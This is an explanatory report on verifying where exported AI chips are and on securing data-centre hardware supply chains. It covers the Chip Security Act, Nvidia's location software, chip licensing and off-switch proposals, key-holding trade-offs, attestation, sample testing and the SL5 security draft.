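Satellite positioning is accurate to a few metres, but the receiver needs a signal from the sky, and a data centre's metal, concrete and electrical noise can interfere with it. An antenna on the roof would receive the signal, but it would report its own position rather than the chips'. Most civilian satellite signals also carry no proof of their origin, so an owner could fake them. Satellite positioning is therefore more precise than a response-time check but less reliable when the owner wants to deceive.

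A physical inspection can establish much more than either, including who uses the servers, but it is expensive and only shows conditions during the visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be random, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the alleged preparations for the official inspection in the Supermicro case support the objection.

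Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers, including machines from Dell and Supermicro. A tracker can expose a diversion while it is happening and provide evidence for a prosecution. But it follows the box, so it is no use once somebody unpacks the server. It also stops working when its battery runs out, while a chip may remain worth smuggling for several years.

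### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can choose to install. They can use it to monitor how their chips are performing in different data centres, and it could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Reuters reported at the time of the announcement that the software would estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

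That makes the software useful to an honest company with GPUs in six countries, but it is not yet a defence against smuggling, because a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

Google has gone further with its own hardware. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the company already tracked the location of its AI chips across its data centres for security. Google owns the buildings, the network and most of the chips, which makes the chips especially easy to track. Neither example shows whether tracking works when a chip's owner wants to hide it.

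### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory for exported data-centre AI chips, but it was not yet law on December 9, 2026. It was one of three chip measures in the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which was due before the House Rules Committee that day and still needed final votes in both chambers (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). A senior House Republican had released the text the day before, and the House could vote on it within the week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

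Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster lead the bill in the House, and Republican Tom Cotton leads a companion bill in the Senate, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. They introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, described his endorsement as significant.

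The most detailed recent version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June. Negotiators may have changed it since. Under that version, the Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms and vary them by region and by company:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company that keeps continuous control of the hardware, or from another entity that Commerce considers reliable;
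- location checks by response time, using software or firmware and a trusted server;
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a prohibited country.

The second option matters a great deal commercially because Microsoft could probably vouch for its own GPUs in Malaysia, while the Commerce Department could require a local competitor to install location software.

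The table shows the deadlines if the president signed the June version at the end of December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | End of 2028 |
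| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the assessment | End of 2030 |

The bill has weakened as it has moved through Congress. The 2025 version required location verification before export, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025*. Rehman notes that it allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms. The committee's March 2026 version allowed a year but still required companies to report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under the June version, Commerce "may" include that requirement in its rules. Without that reporting, BIS might never learn which chips had stopped replying. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly harmed American competitiveness and that its other export-control powers had not solved the problem.

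The cost to the government is too small to be a serious objection. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more staff, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. But the estimate covers writing rules, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. It doesn't include a large team of inspectors to visit data centres abroad, so companies would have to do most of the checking.

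The main technical objection came from the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster replied in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. According to Newsroom America, he recalled them saying "yeah, of course we can do this". This is one sponsor's account of unwritten conversations, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. But it is believable, because Nvidia already sells software, Fleet Intelligence, that estimates which country a chip is in. The association's stronger objection is that the requirements are untested, since nobody has published a trial with owners who were trying to evade the check.

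Honest buyers might benefit from the requirement. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), argued that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Accepting the requirement in return for easier access would appeal to an Indonesian bank that now needs a licence because of its location. However, the June version would only have Commerce consider recommending such flexibility, so buyers would take on the burden with no guarantee of looser controls.

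### Chips that need permission to keep working

A location check reports a problem but doesn't stop the chip from running. Several proposals would also let someone stop the chip by withholding permission it needs to keep running. They don't rely on sending an "off" command because a smuggler could block it by keeping the chip disconnected.

CNAS calls this offline licensing. The chip holds a licence for a certain amount of computation, uses it up as it runs, and slows down or stops when the licence is exhausted. The same working paper describes a milder restriction that limits fast communication to a fixed number of chips. A buyer could serve users or do ordinary scientific work but could not connect enough chips to train a frontier model.

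Firmware would be the quickest way to introduce licences. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, suggest that modified firmware on existing accelerators could require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Chips with secure boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so their firmware is harder to replace than ordinary software. But the existing hardware wasn't designed to enforce licences, which would limit the security of this approach.

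Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a much stronger version, with thousands of small circuits called security blocks spread through each accelerator. Each block works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
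4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and at zero the block stops a small but essential part of the chip, such as a switch that routes data.

An attacker normally needs only one success, but with so many blocks on a chip, they would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits those blocks control, then repeat the work on the next chip. Taking a chip apart also wouldn't reveal the private key needed to create licences, because the blocks contain only a public key, which can check a licence but can't create one.

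Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion, so space is not much of an obstacle. The security claim is less certain because Petrie supports it with argument and has not reported making such a chip and attacking it. Petrie also recommends imaging a sample of finished chips to check that nobody has tampered with the blocks, but Karadağ and colleagues concluded that nobody can properly verify chips from current manufacturing processes.

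Petrie and Aarne's own proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), has the broader aim of letting a developer prove something about its work, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the model or the data. A "guarantee processor" beside or inside the accelerator would monitor the work and check it against rules. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. For proof about past work, the enclosure would only need to show whether someone had opened it. A promise about future work would also require the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently when it detected an intrusion, because the owner could otherwise break in later and ignore the rules.

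One version would put the guarantee processor in the network card, where it could monitor the data entering and leaving the accelerator. Another company might be able to build this version without the accelerator maker's help. The rules could change, but only if enough of the parties named in advance approved the update.

Delay is a serious weakness of the versions that need new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would become useless for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after that, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. If manufacturers began work in January 2027, the older chips would become useless for this purpose between late 2030 and late 2034.

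| Mechanism | Can it stop a chip? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | No | A real product that customers may choose to use |
| Compulsory location checks | No | In a defence bill that is not yet law |
| Limits on connecting chips | It restricts their use | On paper |
| Licences enforced by firmware | Yes | On paper for AI export control, though some chipmakers already use licences to switch features on and off |
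| FlexHEG | Yes, in some versions | On paper, apart from a prototype that measures power use |
| Thousands of security blocks | Yes | On paper |

### The dispute over the H20

China objects to these mechanisms mainly because a rival country would control them. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20 on July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said Washington would let it resume selling the chip. The regulator cited the alleged backdoor and American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. By August, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying H20s.

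The regulator published no technical evidence, and China had a commercial motive, since Huawei stood to gain sales. But the suspicion had some basis, because the Chip Security Act had been before Congress for two months and its supporters were openly arguing that Nvidia could add location checks to its chips. When the measures moved into the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

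In an August 2025 Nvidia blog post, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control that hackers could exploit, and that discovering one would damage trust in American technology. His main example was the Clipper chip. He said a kill switch differs from the feature that lets people find or wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature.

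CNAS, which supports hardware controls, agrees that the Clipper chip was a bad design but argues that a good mechanism needs neither secret monitoring nor an insecure back door. It contrasts the Clipper chip with the Secure Enclave in Apple's iPhones, which enforces rules about software while protecting the user. Petrie and Aarne would publish their design as open source so that buyers could audit it. The lawmakers reply that they are asking for less than Nvidia fears. The June version of the bill states that it does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that restricts a chip by location, a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

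That clause means only that the bill doesn't order Commerce to require a kill switch, and another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. A foreign buyer worried about a future American government would want an explicit ban.

Nvidia's argument is persuasive against a secret or permanent off-switch, but much less so against a location check. Someone who broke into the location servers could falsify reports of where chips are, which would be embarrassing and might lead to a wrongful investigation, but the chips would keep working. A distrustful buyer could reply that location software might be the first step, since Nvidia signs the firmware and could add a restriction in a later update. But Nvidia could do that to any GPU whose firmware it controls, with or without the Chip Security Act. Publishing the code would help if the buyer could confirm that the chip was running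 the published version.

### Who should hold the keys

A licensing system would create a new target, the key used to sign licences. An attacker who stole it could authorise any number of smuggled chips. Destroying every copy could leave legitimate chips permanently unable to run, and an attacker might prefer that in a war. If a single key controlled thousands of servers, an intelligence service would no longer need to plant anything in them.

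Petrie treats both theft and loss of keys as serious risks. His remedies include storing keys in specialised hardware, keeping encrypted backups in different places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign. Requiring more signatures reduces the risk from theft but increases the risk from loss or refusal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of five parties has a 5% chance of having its key stolen over ten years and a 5% chance of losing it or refusing to use it, and that the risks are independent.

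| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can issue licences | Chance that nobody can issue them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | Almost zero |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost zero | 23% |

Requiring three of the five parties is much safer than either extreme. The risks would not really be independent if all five were American companies using the same security equipment, or if one government could give orders to three of them.

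The length of each licence involves a similar choice. Petrie suggests several days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or bring licences in by satellite or on a storage device. A smuggled chip could then keep working for a few days after the authoriser cut it off, which is a small drawback. A one-hour licence would stop the chip sooner, but a two-hour network failure could also stop every honest customer's chips.

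No possible keyholder is acceptable to everyone. If the US government held the keys alone, allies as well as rivals would be buying computers that Washington could turn off. Nvidia would be a more familiar keyholder, but American law could compel it to use the keys. Giving the buyer's government a veto would reassure the buyer but might defeat the purpose, because that government could protect a local smuggler. Shared control makes most sense for an agreement that all the parties want to keep, such as a treaty limiting large training runs, the kind of use Petrie and Aarne have in mind. It suits export controls poorly, because they are meant to deny chips to one of the parties.

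Location reporting is therefore the better first step against smuggling. It would give BIS leads it now lacks, and it could start with software on existing chips. Adding a remote off-switch would also deprive smugglers of working chips, but every honest buyer would then depend on someone else to keep the keys that control it secure.

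## How an operator can check hardware it did not make

A secret key inside a chip can help an exporter locate the chip and help its owner detect tampering. The owner also needs other checks, because the key reveals nothing about most of the server. Suppose a cloud company orders 10,000 accelerators for a data centre that will hold a frontier model's weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, preliminary draft, March 2026) gives the most demanding public guidance for such a site. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, which means protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the most capable states.

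The table follows the shipment from the order to daily use.

| Step | What a good result shows | Whom the operator must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier records | Which companies made and sold the parts | The companies that wrote the records |
| Custody in transit | Nobody opened the crate after sealing | Whoever packed and sealed it |
| Inspection | The board matches a reference | Whoever supplied the reference |
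| Firmware check | The stored firmware matches a known version | Whoever wrote that version |
| Attestation | A chip with a certified key reports approved firmware | The chip's designer, its foundry and whoever installed the key |
| Sample testing | The sampled units passed the tests | The makers of all the other units |
| Monitoring in use | Nobody has noticed any misbehaviour so far | The makers of the monitoring equipment |

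### Records, seals and inspection

Thiergart and colleagues want operators to list their direct suppliers, record what each one sells and rate how critical it is. Contracts should pass the security requirements down to subcontractors, and the operator should look into suppliers four or five steps away. Tracing suppliers that far is ambitious for a rack with 1.3 million components, since even Nvidia has limited knowledge of its suppliers' suppliers. In practice, records are most useful for spotting changes. A new factory, different packaging or an unfamiliar seller is a good reason to inspect a delivery more closely.

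The operator can protect the shipment by sending someone to watch the packing, put numbered seals on the crates and photograph the seals. The receiving staff then compare the seals with the photographs. This works only if an attacker can't copy the seals, and the NSA's staff were evidently good at repacking the equipment they intercepted. A broken seal may have an innocent cause, such as a customs inspection, so the operator should set that crate aside for a full examination.

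The draft calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests at the data centre, before first use and periodically afterwards. An inspector with a clean board for comparison should be able to spot an extra component. But if the assembler altered every board, the reference board will contain the same extra component, so the designer's own drawings are a better reference. None of these tests reveals a change inside a chip. Finding one takes an electron microscope and usually destroys the chip.

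Staff should read the firmware directly from its memory chip with separate equipment, because a compromised server could return a clean copy instead of the firmware it runs. They can then overwrite the firmware with a known version. But some boot code is permanent, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that checking it may require taking a chip apart and scanning the memory that holds the first code to run.

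Genuine firmware can still be unsafe, as the flaws in BMC software showed, so the operator also needs someone to review it. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, set up a scheme in which approved outside reviewers examine devices and firmware and publish their reports. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, the scheme did not set out what manufacturers should build, and the group added specific requirements for each type of device in January 2026.

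### What attestation proves

Attestation is a cryptographic proof from a device of its identity and of the firmware it is running. A typical version works like this:

1. During production, the maker installs a secret identity key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, its permanent boot code calculates a hash of the next piece of firmware before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes.
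3. The chip adds each new hash to a running measurement: new measurement = H(old measurement, hash of the next piece), where H is the hash function.
4. The operator sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it together with the final measurement.
5. The operator checks the certificate and signature, then compares the measurement with a reference value for approved firmware.

Each measurement depends on all the earlier ones, so malicious firmware that loads late can't erase the record that it loaded. As in a location check, the random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. A developer can therefore require a valid attestation before it sends its weights to a server, even if it doesn't trust the server's operating system. Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators to check one another the same way before they exchange data.

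Attestation can't detect changes made to a chip before it received its key. The foundry prints the circuits first, and the maker adds the key later. If the masks already contained a hardware Trojan, the maker unknowingly gives the altered chip a genuine key and certifies it. The measurement doesn't help because it covers the firmware, not the transistors that run it. A Trojan could leak data without affecting the measuring circuits, or it could make them report the expected value whatever firmware was running. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a back door installed during manufacturing can "bypass all other security mechanisms".

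Permanent boot code has a similar weakness. Baker and colleagues point out that firmware in effect attests to itself, so malicious code in the first stage could hide itself.

Attestation is much better at detecting later changes. A substitute chip has no certified key, and altered firmware produces a different measurement. Attestation may miss an extra component on the board, because nothing measures it. An attacker who steals the maker's signing key could produce malicious firmware with a valid signature. The operator can guard against this by accepting only firmware versions on its own approved list, and the maker can revoke the stolen key.

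An attestation at startup also provides little evidence of what happens an hour later. Baker and colleagues suggest issuing challenges at random times, or using a counter in the hardware to record how long it has run without properly signed firmware.

### How many chips to test

Some checks are too slow or destructive to use on every chip, so the operator has to pick a sample. If it picks chips at random from a large delivery:

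chance of missing every altered chip = (1 − f × d)ⁿ

Here f is the fraction of chips that are altered, d is the chance that a test detects an altered chip, and n is the number tested. If 1% of the chips are altered and the test always detects them, the probability of finding none in 100 tested chips is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The operator needs to test 299 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The size of the delivery hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

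| Altered chips | Chance that a test detects one | Chips tested | Chance of missing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100 | 37% |
| 1% | 100% | 300 | 5% |
| 1% | 50% | 300 | 22% |
| 1% | 10% | 300 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 300 | 97% |

The rows with imperfect tests are optimistic because they assume that each altered chip gives the test another independent chance to detect the Trojan. If the 10% is instead the chance that the test works on this kind of Trojan at all, the chance of missing the Trojan is more than 90%. A test that doesn't work on it will miss it whether the operator tests 300 chips or all 10,000.

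The last row covers targeted tampering. An attacker who wants a way into the data centre may need to alter only one machine, and random sampling is nearly useless against that. The attacker could also wait and alter a replacement part, which often gets less scrutiny than the original order. The operator should therefore choose the samples itself, after delivery, and include spare parts.

Sampling works best against widespread tampering, such as a Trojan in the masks. A big buyer can afford to test a large sample. At roughly $25,000 for a chip of the H100's generation, destroying 300 chips would cost about $7.5 million, or 3% of the value of a 10,000-chip delivery. The main obstacle is that no reliable test exists for current chips.

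### Watching the hardware in use

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, notes that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Operators could easily mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure.

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor gets a calculation wrong without reporting an error. Many defective chips pass the factory's tests and produce these errors later. Google looks for them by screening its hardware, checking results in software and building in redundancy. The same methods could catch some sabotage, since the operator can repeat part of a calculation on a second chip and compare the answers.

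Two chips with the same Trojan might give the same wrong answer, so Baker and colleagues suggest comparing devices from different suppliers. But different designs round numbers slightly differently, so the operator would have to allow small discrepancies, and a careful saboteur might keep the Trojan's errors within that margin. Monitoring also can't rule out a Trojan that hasn't been triggered yet.

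### What the SL5 draft requires

The American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. A non-profit task force is now turning the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), into a standard. It wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier AI organisations falls short of SL5.

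The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people who work for years with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Such an attacker could use several of the methods in the table above at once, for example by recruiting an engineer at a supplier and intercepting spare parts.

Ten of the draft's 14 controls on acquisition and supply chains mainly tell the operator to apply SP 800-161, NIST's existing guidance for organisations of all kinds. That guidance is a sensible starting point, but NIST did not write it for accelerators. The draft also mentions the Trusted Foundry programme, under which the US Defense Department approves chip suppliers for government work. Private companies generally can't use it unless they have a government contract, and Thiergart and colleagues expect it to help with only some components.

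The other four controls deal with accelerators directly:

- **Contracts:** The buyer must specify security features such as attestation, protected memory and encrypted links between chips.
- **Tamper protection in use:** It must cover the computing cores and memory as well as the key store, because data is unencrypted while the chip works on it. The chip might erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion.
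- **Tamper protection in production:** The chip's maker must guard against alterations during design, manufacturing and integration.
- **Sample testing:** Before accepting a delivery, the operator tests some accelerators to confirm that the host computer can't read protected memory, that attestation gives valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

These tests should find a feature that the maker left out or built badly. They would rarely find a Trojan, because a competent attacker would leave the security features working until the Trojan is triggered. The draft does not set a sample size.

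Thiergart and colleagues also find gaps in current accelerators. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected mode in the server's CPU to isolate their memory and verify code, so the operator has to trust a second chip. Under SL5, the accelerator would control both functions. Commercial makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, which is a serious omission if a state might gain physical access to the hardware.

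The third gap concerns the order in which programs run. An accelerator may check that each operation has a valid signature, but a compromised host could still arrange approved operations into a sequence that copies secret data out. One remedy is firmware that accepts only approved sequences, which a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC demonstrated. The other is to combine many steps into a few large programs that engineers have checked as a whole, which doesn't need the chipmaker's help but makes the developer's work harder.

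Buyers can't add most of the missing features later, because the chipmaker has to include them before it sends the design to the foundry. A leading AI chip takes a year or longer to design, so customers who want these features in a data centre that opens in 2028 need to ask for them now. Accelerators are scarce, so a chipmaker has little reason to redesign a product for one customer. A handful of the largest cloud companies asking for the same features would have a much better chance of getting them than one developer would.

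### NIST's draft and RAND's SL3

| | SL5 draft | RAND's SL3 standard | NIST's SP 800-239 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The most capable states | Criminal groups and insiders | A range, with no defined level |
| Treatment of suppliers | 14 controls, mostly existing guidance | Not public | Describes the threat but leaves suppliers to separate work |
| Latest known status | Version 0.1, March 2026 | Presented in July 2026 | Draft of July 27, 2026; comments closed on September 25 |

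In SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson describe the hardware supply chain as "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured", but the draft covers only the computing environment. A related NIST effort covers suppliers, staff, buildings, power and cooling. The draft recommends a hardware root of trust, a protected component that checks firmware and guards keys. This helps after delivery but misses the same problems as attestation.

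The draft is voluntary for private companies. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), says that earlier NIST publications became contract requirements and that this one could too. That might help hardware buyers, since a federal contract requirement would give suppliers a stronger reason to cooperate than a single customer's request.

RAND presented its SL3 standard at a NIST workshop on July 22, 2026, according to the agenda (NIST, 2026), but does not appear to have published the text. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3 today. If that is right, they are reasonably protected against criminals and their own staff, but not against an intelligence service. Intelligence services carry out most hardware tampering, so an operator that fully met SL3 could still be exposed to it.

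The SL5 task force presented its own draft at the same workshop, along with a separate draft on buildings. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) lists the supply chain among the workshop's topics. So American guidance on AI hardware suppliers consists mainly of a general NIST publication, one early draft and work in progress.

### Several suppliers or a few well-vetted ones

Thiergart and colleagues ask for both diverse suppliers and lists of approved ones. These aims conflict because each additional supplier takes time to vet. Which aim matters more depends on how the parts fit together.

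Suppose an ordinary supplier has a 5% chance of delivering compromised hardware, and intensive vetting would reduce that to 2%. Suppose also that the risks are independent and that compromised hardware allows both theft and sabotage. (The percentages are only illustrative.)

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can get the data | Chance that a saboteur can stop everything |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary supplier | 5% | 5% |
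| One well-vetted supplier | 2% | 2% |
| Two ordinary suppliers side by side, each with half the work | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Two ordinary suppliers in series, so that data passes through both | 0.25% | 9.75% |

Using two brands of accelerator in parallel makes a complete stoppage unlikely, but if both hold the model weights, a thief needs only one of them to be compromised. With two encryption devices in series, a thief must defeat both, but a failure of either one cuts the link. The SL5 draft requires connections between sites to use two encryptors in series, from different manufacturers.

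For accelerators that hold valuable weights, one or two well-vetted suppliers are probably safer than several ordinary ones. Accelerators from different designers are also less independent than they seem, since TSMC fabricates Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips. A second designer gives some protection against a Trojan in the first designer's files, but much less against one inserted at the foundry. Using more suppliers makes sense for power units and cooling equipment, which never handle the weights.

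### Limiting the harm from a bad part

No combination of these checks can guarantee clean hardware, so the operator should also plan for a compromised part. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) starts with the losses an operator must prevent and lists threats later. For instance, an operator worried about losing its model weights can restrict every way out of the building, even if it doesn't know which component might be compromised.

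Thiergart and colleagues apply this idea to the network. Servers that hold the most valuable weights sit in a separate enclave, and hardware at its boundary limits how much data can leave per second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, is 8 trillion bits. Sending it out would take 93 days at one million bits per second, and about two and a half years at a tenth of that speed.

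The limit holds even if every accelerator in the enclave is compromised, as long as the boundary device is sound, so it is worth spending the most on vetting that device. An attacker could steal the weights faster by compressing them, and the draft has not yet set a speed. The limit also does little to protect small secrets, such as a description of a new training method, and does not stop an altered chip from corrupting a model.

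An implant with its own radio could send data without using the network. The draft therefore requires shielded racks in the enclave that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter design for sites that only run finished models. The design divides the building's systems into separate parts, connects them with links that can physically carry data in only one direction, and uses simple purpose-built components that engineers can verify mathematically. Simple components also leave an attacker fewer places to hide something. RAND argues that operators could build such sites today, but that the limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for most commercial services. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials.

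These restrictions make training harder. Any transfer above an enclave's limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices, which Thiergart and colleagues concede may make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

### When the data centre is abroad

A rack of AI hardware is harder to protect in a foreign country, mainly because the host government has powers that an ordinary intruder lacks. Its customs officers can lawfully open the crates. It may be able to order local staff to cooperate in secret, and in a dispute it could seize the building. Changing suppliers doesn't help if the host government is the likely attacker.

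Staffing is another difficulty, because at SL5 only people with the highest level of vetting may enter the secure area unescorted, and two authorised people must be there at all times. The vetting follows an American government questionnaire, and the draft leaves open how to screen non-US citizens to the same standard. The rule on large transfers would also mean carrying a company's encrypted model weights through customs.

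Attestation is more valuable abroad because it lets the developer check a server without relying on anyone in the building. The developer can keep the decryption key for its weights at home and release it only to an accelerator that passes attestation. If the host seizes the site after a power cut, it gets encrypted files and empty memory. But if the host's engineers reach running accelerators, they can attempt the physical attacks that commercial chipmakers don't design against. Until accelerators have stronger tamper protection, developers have good reason to keep their most valuable weights out of countries they don't trust and to run less sensitive models there.

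Remote evidence about the building could help too. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes linking attestations from the hardware with tamper-evident cameras and entry logs, then letting outsiders check the combined record. Response-time checks could add evidence that the servers have not left the region. An exporter could use this record to show that a site in Malaysia still has the servers it bought. The record would be much harder to fake than the leases and dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

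The host country also has reason to be suspicious, since it may depend on foreign hardware that it can't fully inspect. It would probably object to cameras that only an American company controlled. The operator, the host and the exporter could instead share a system that gives each of them the same records and prevents any one of them from altering the records alone. This would take longer to negotiate but would be more likely to last.
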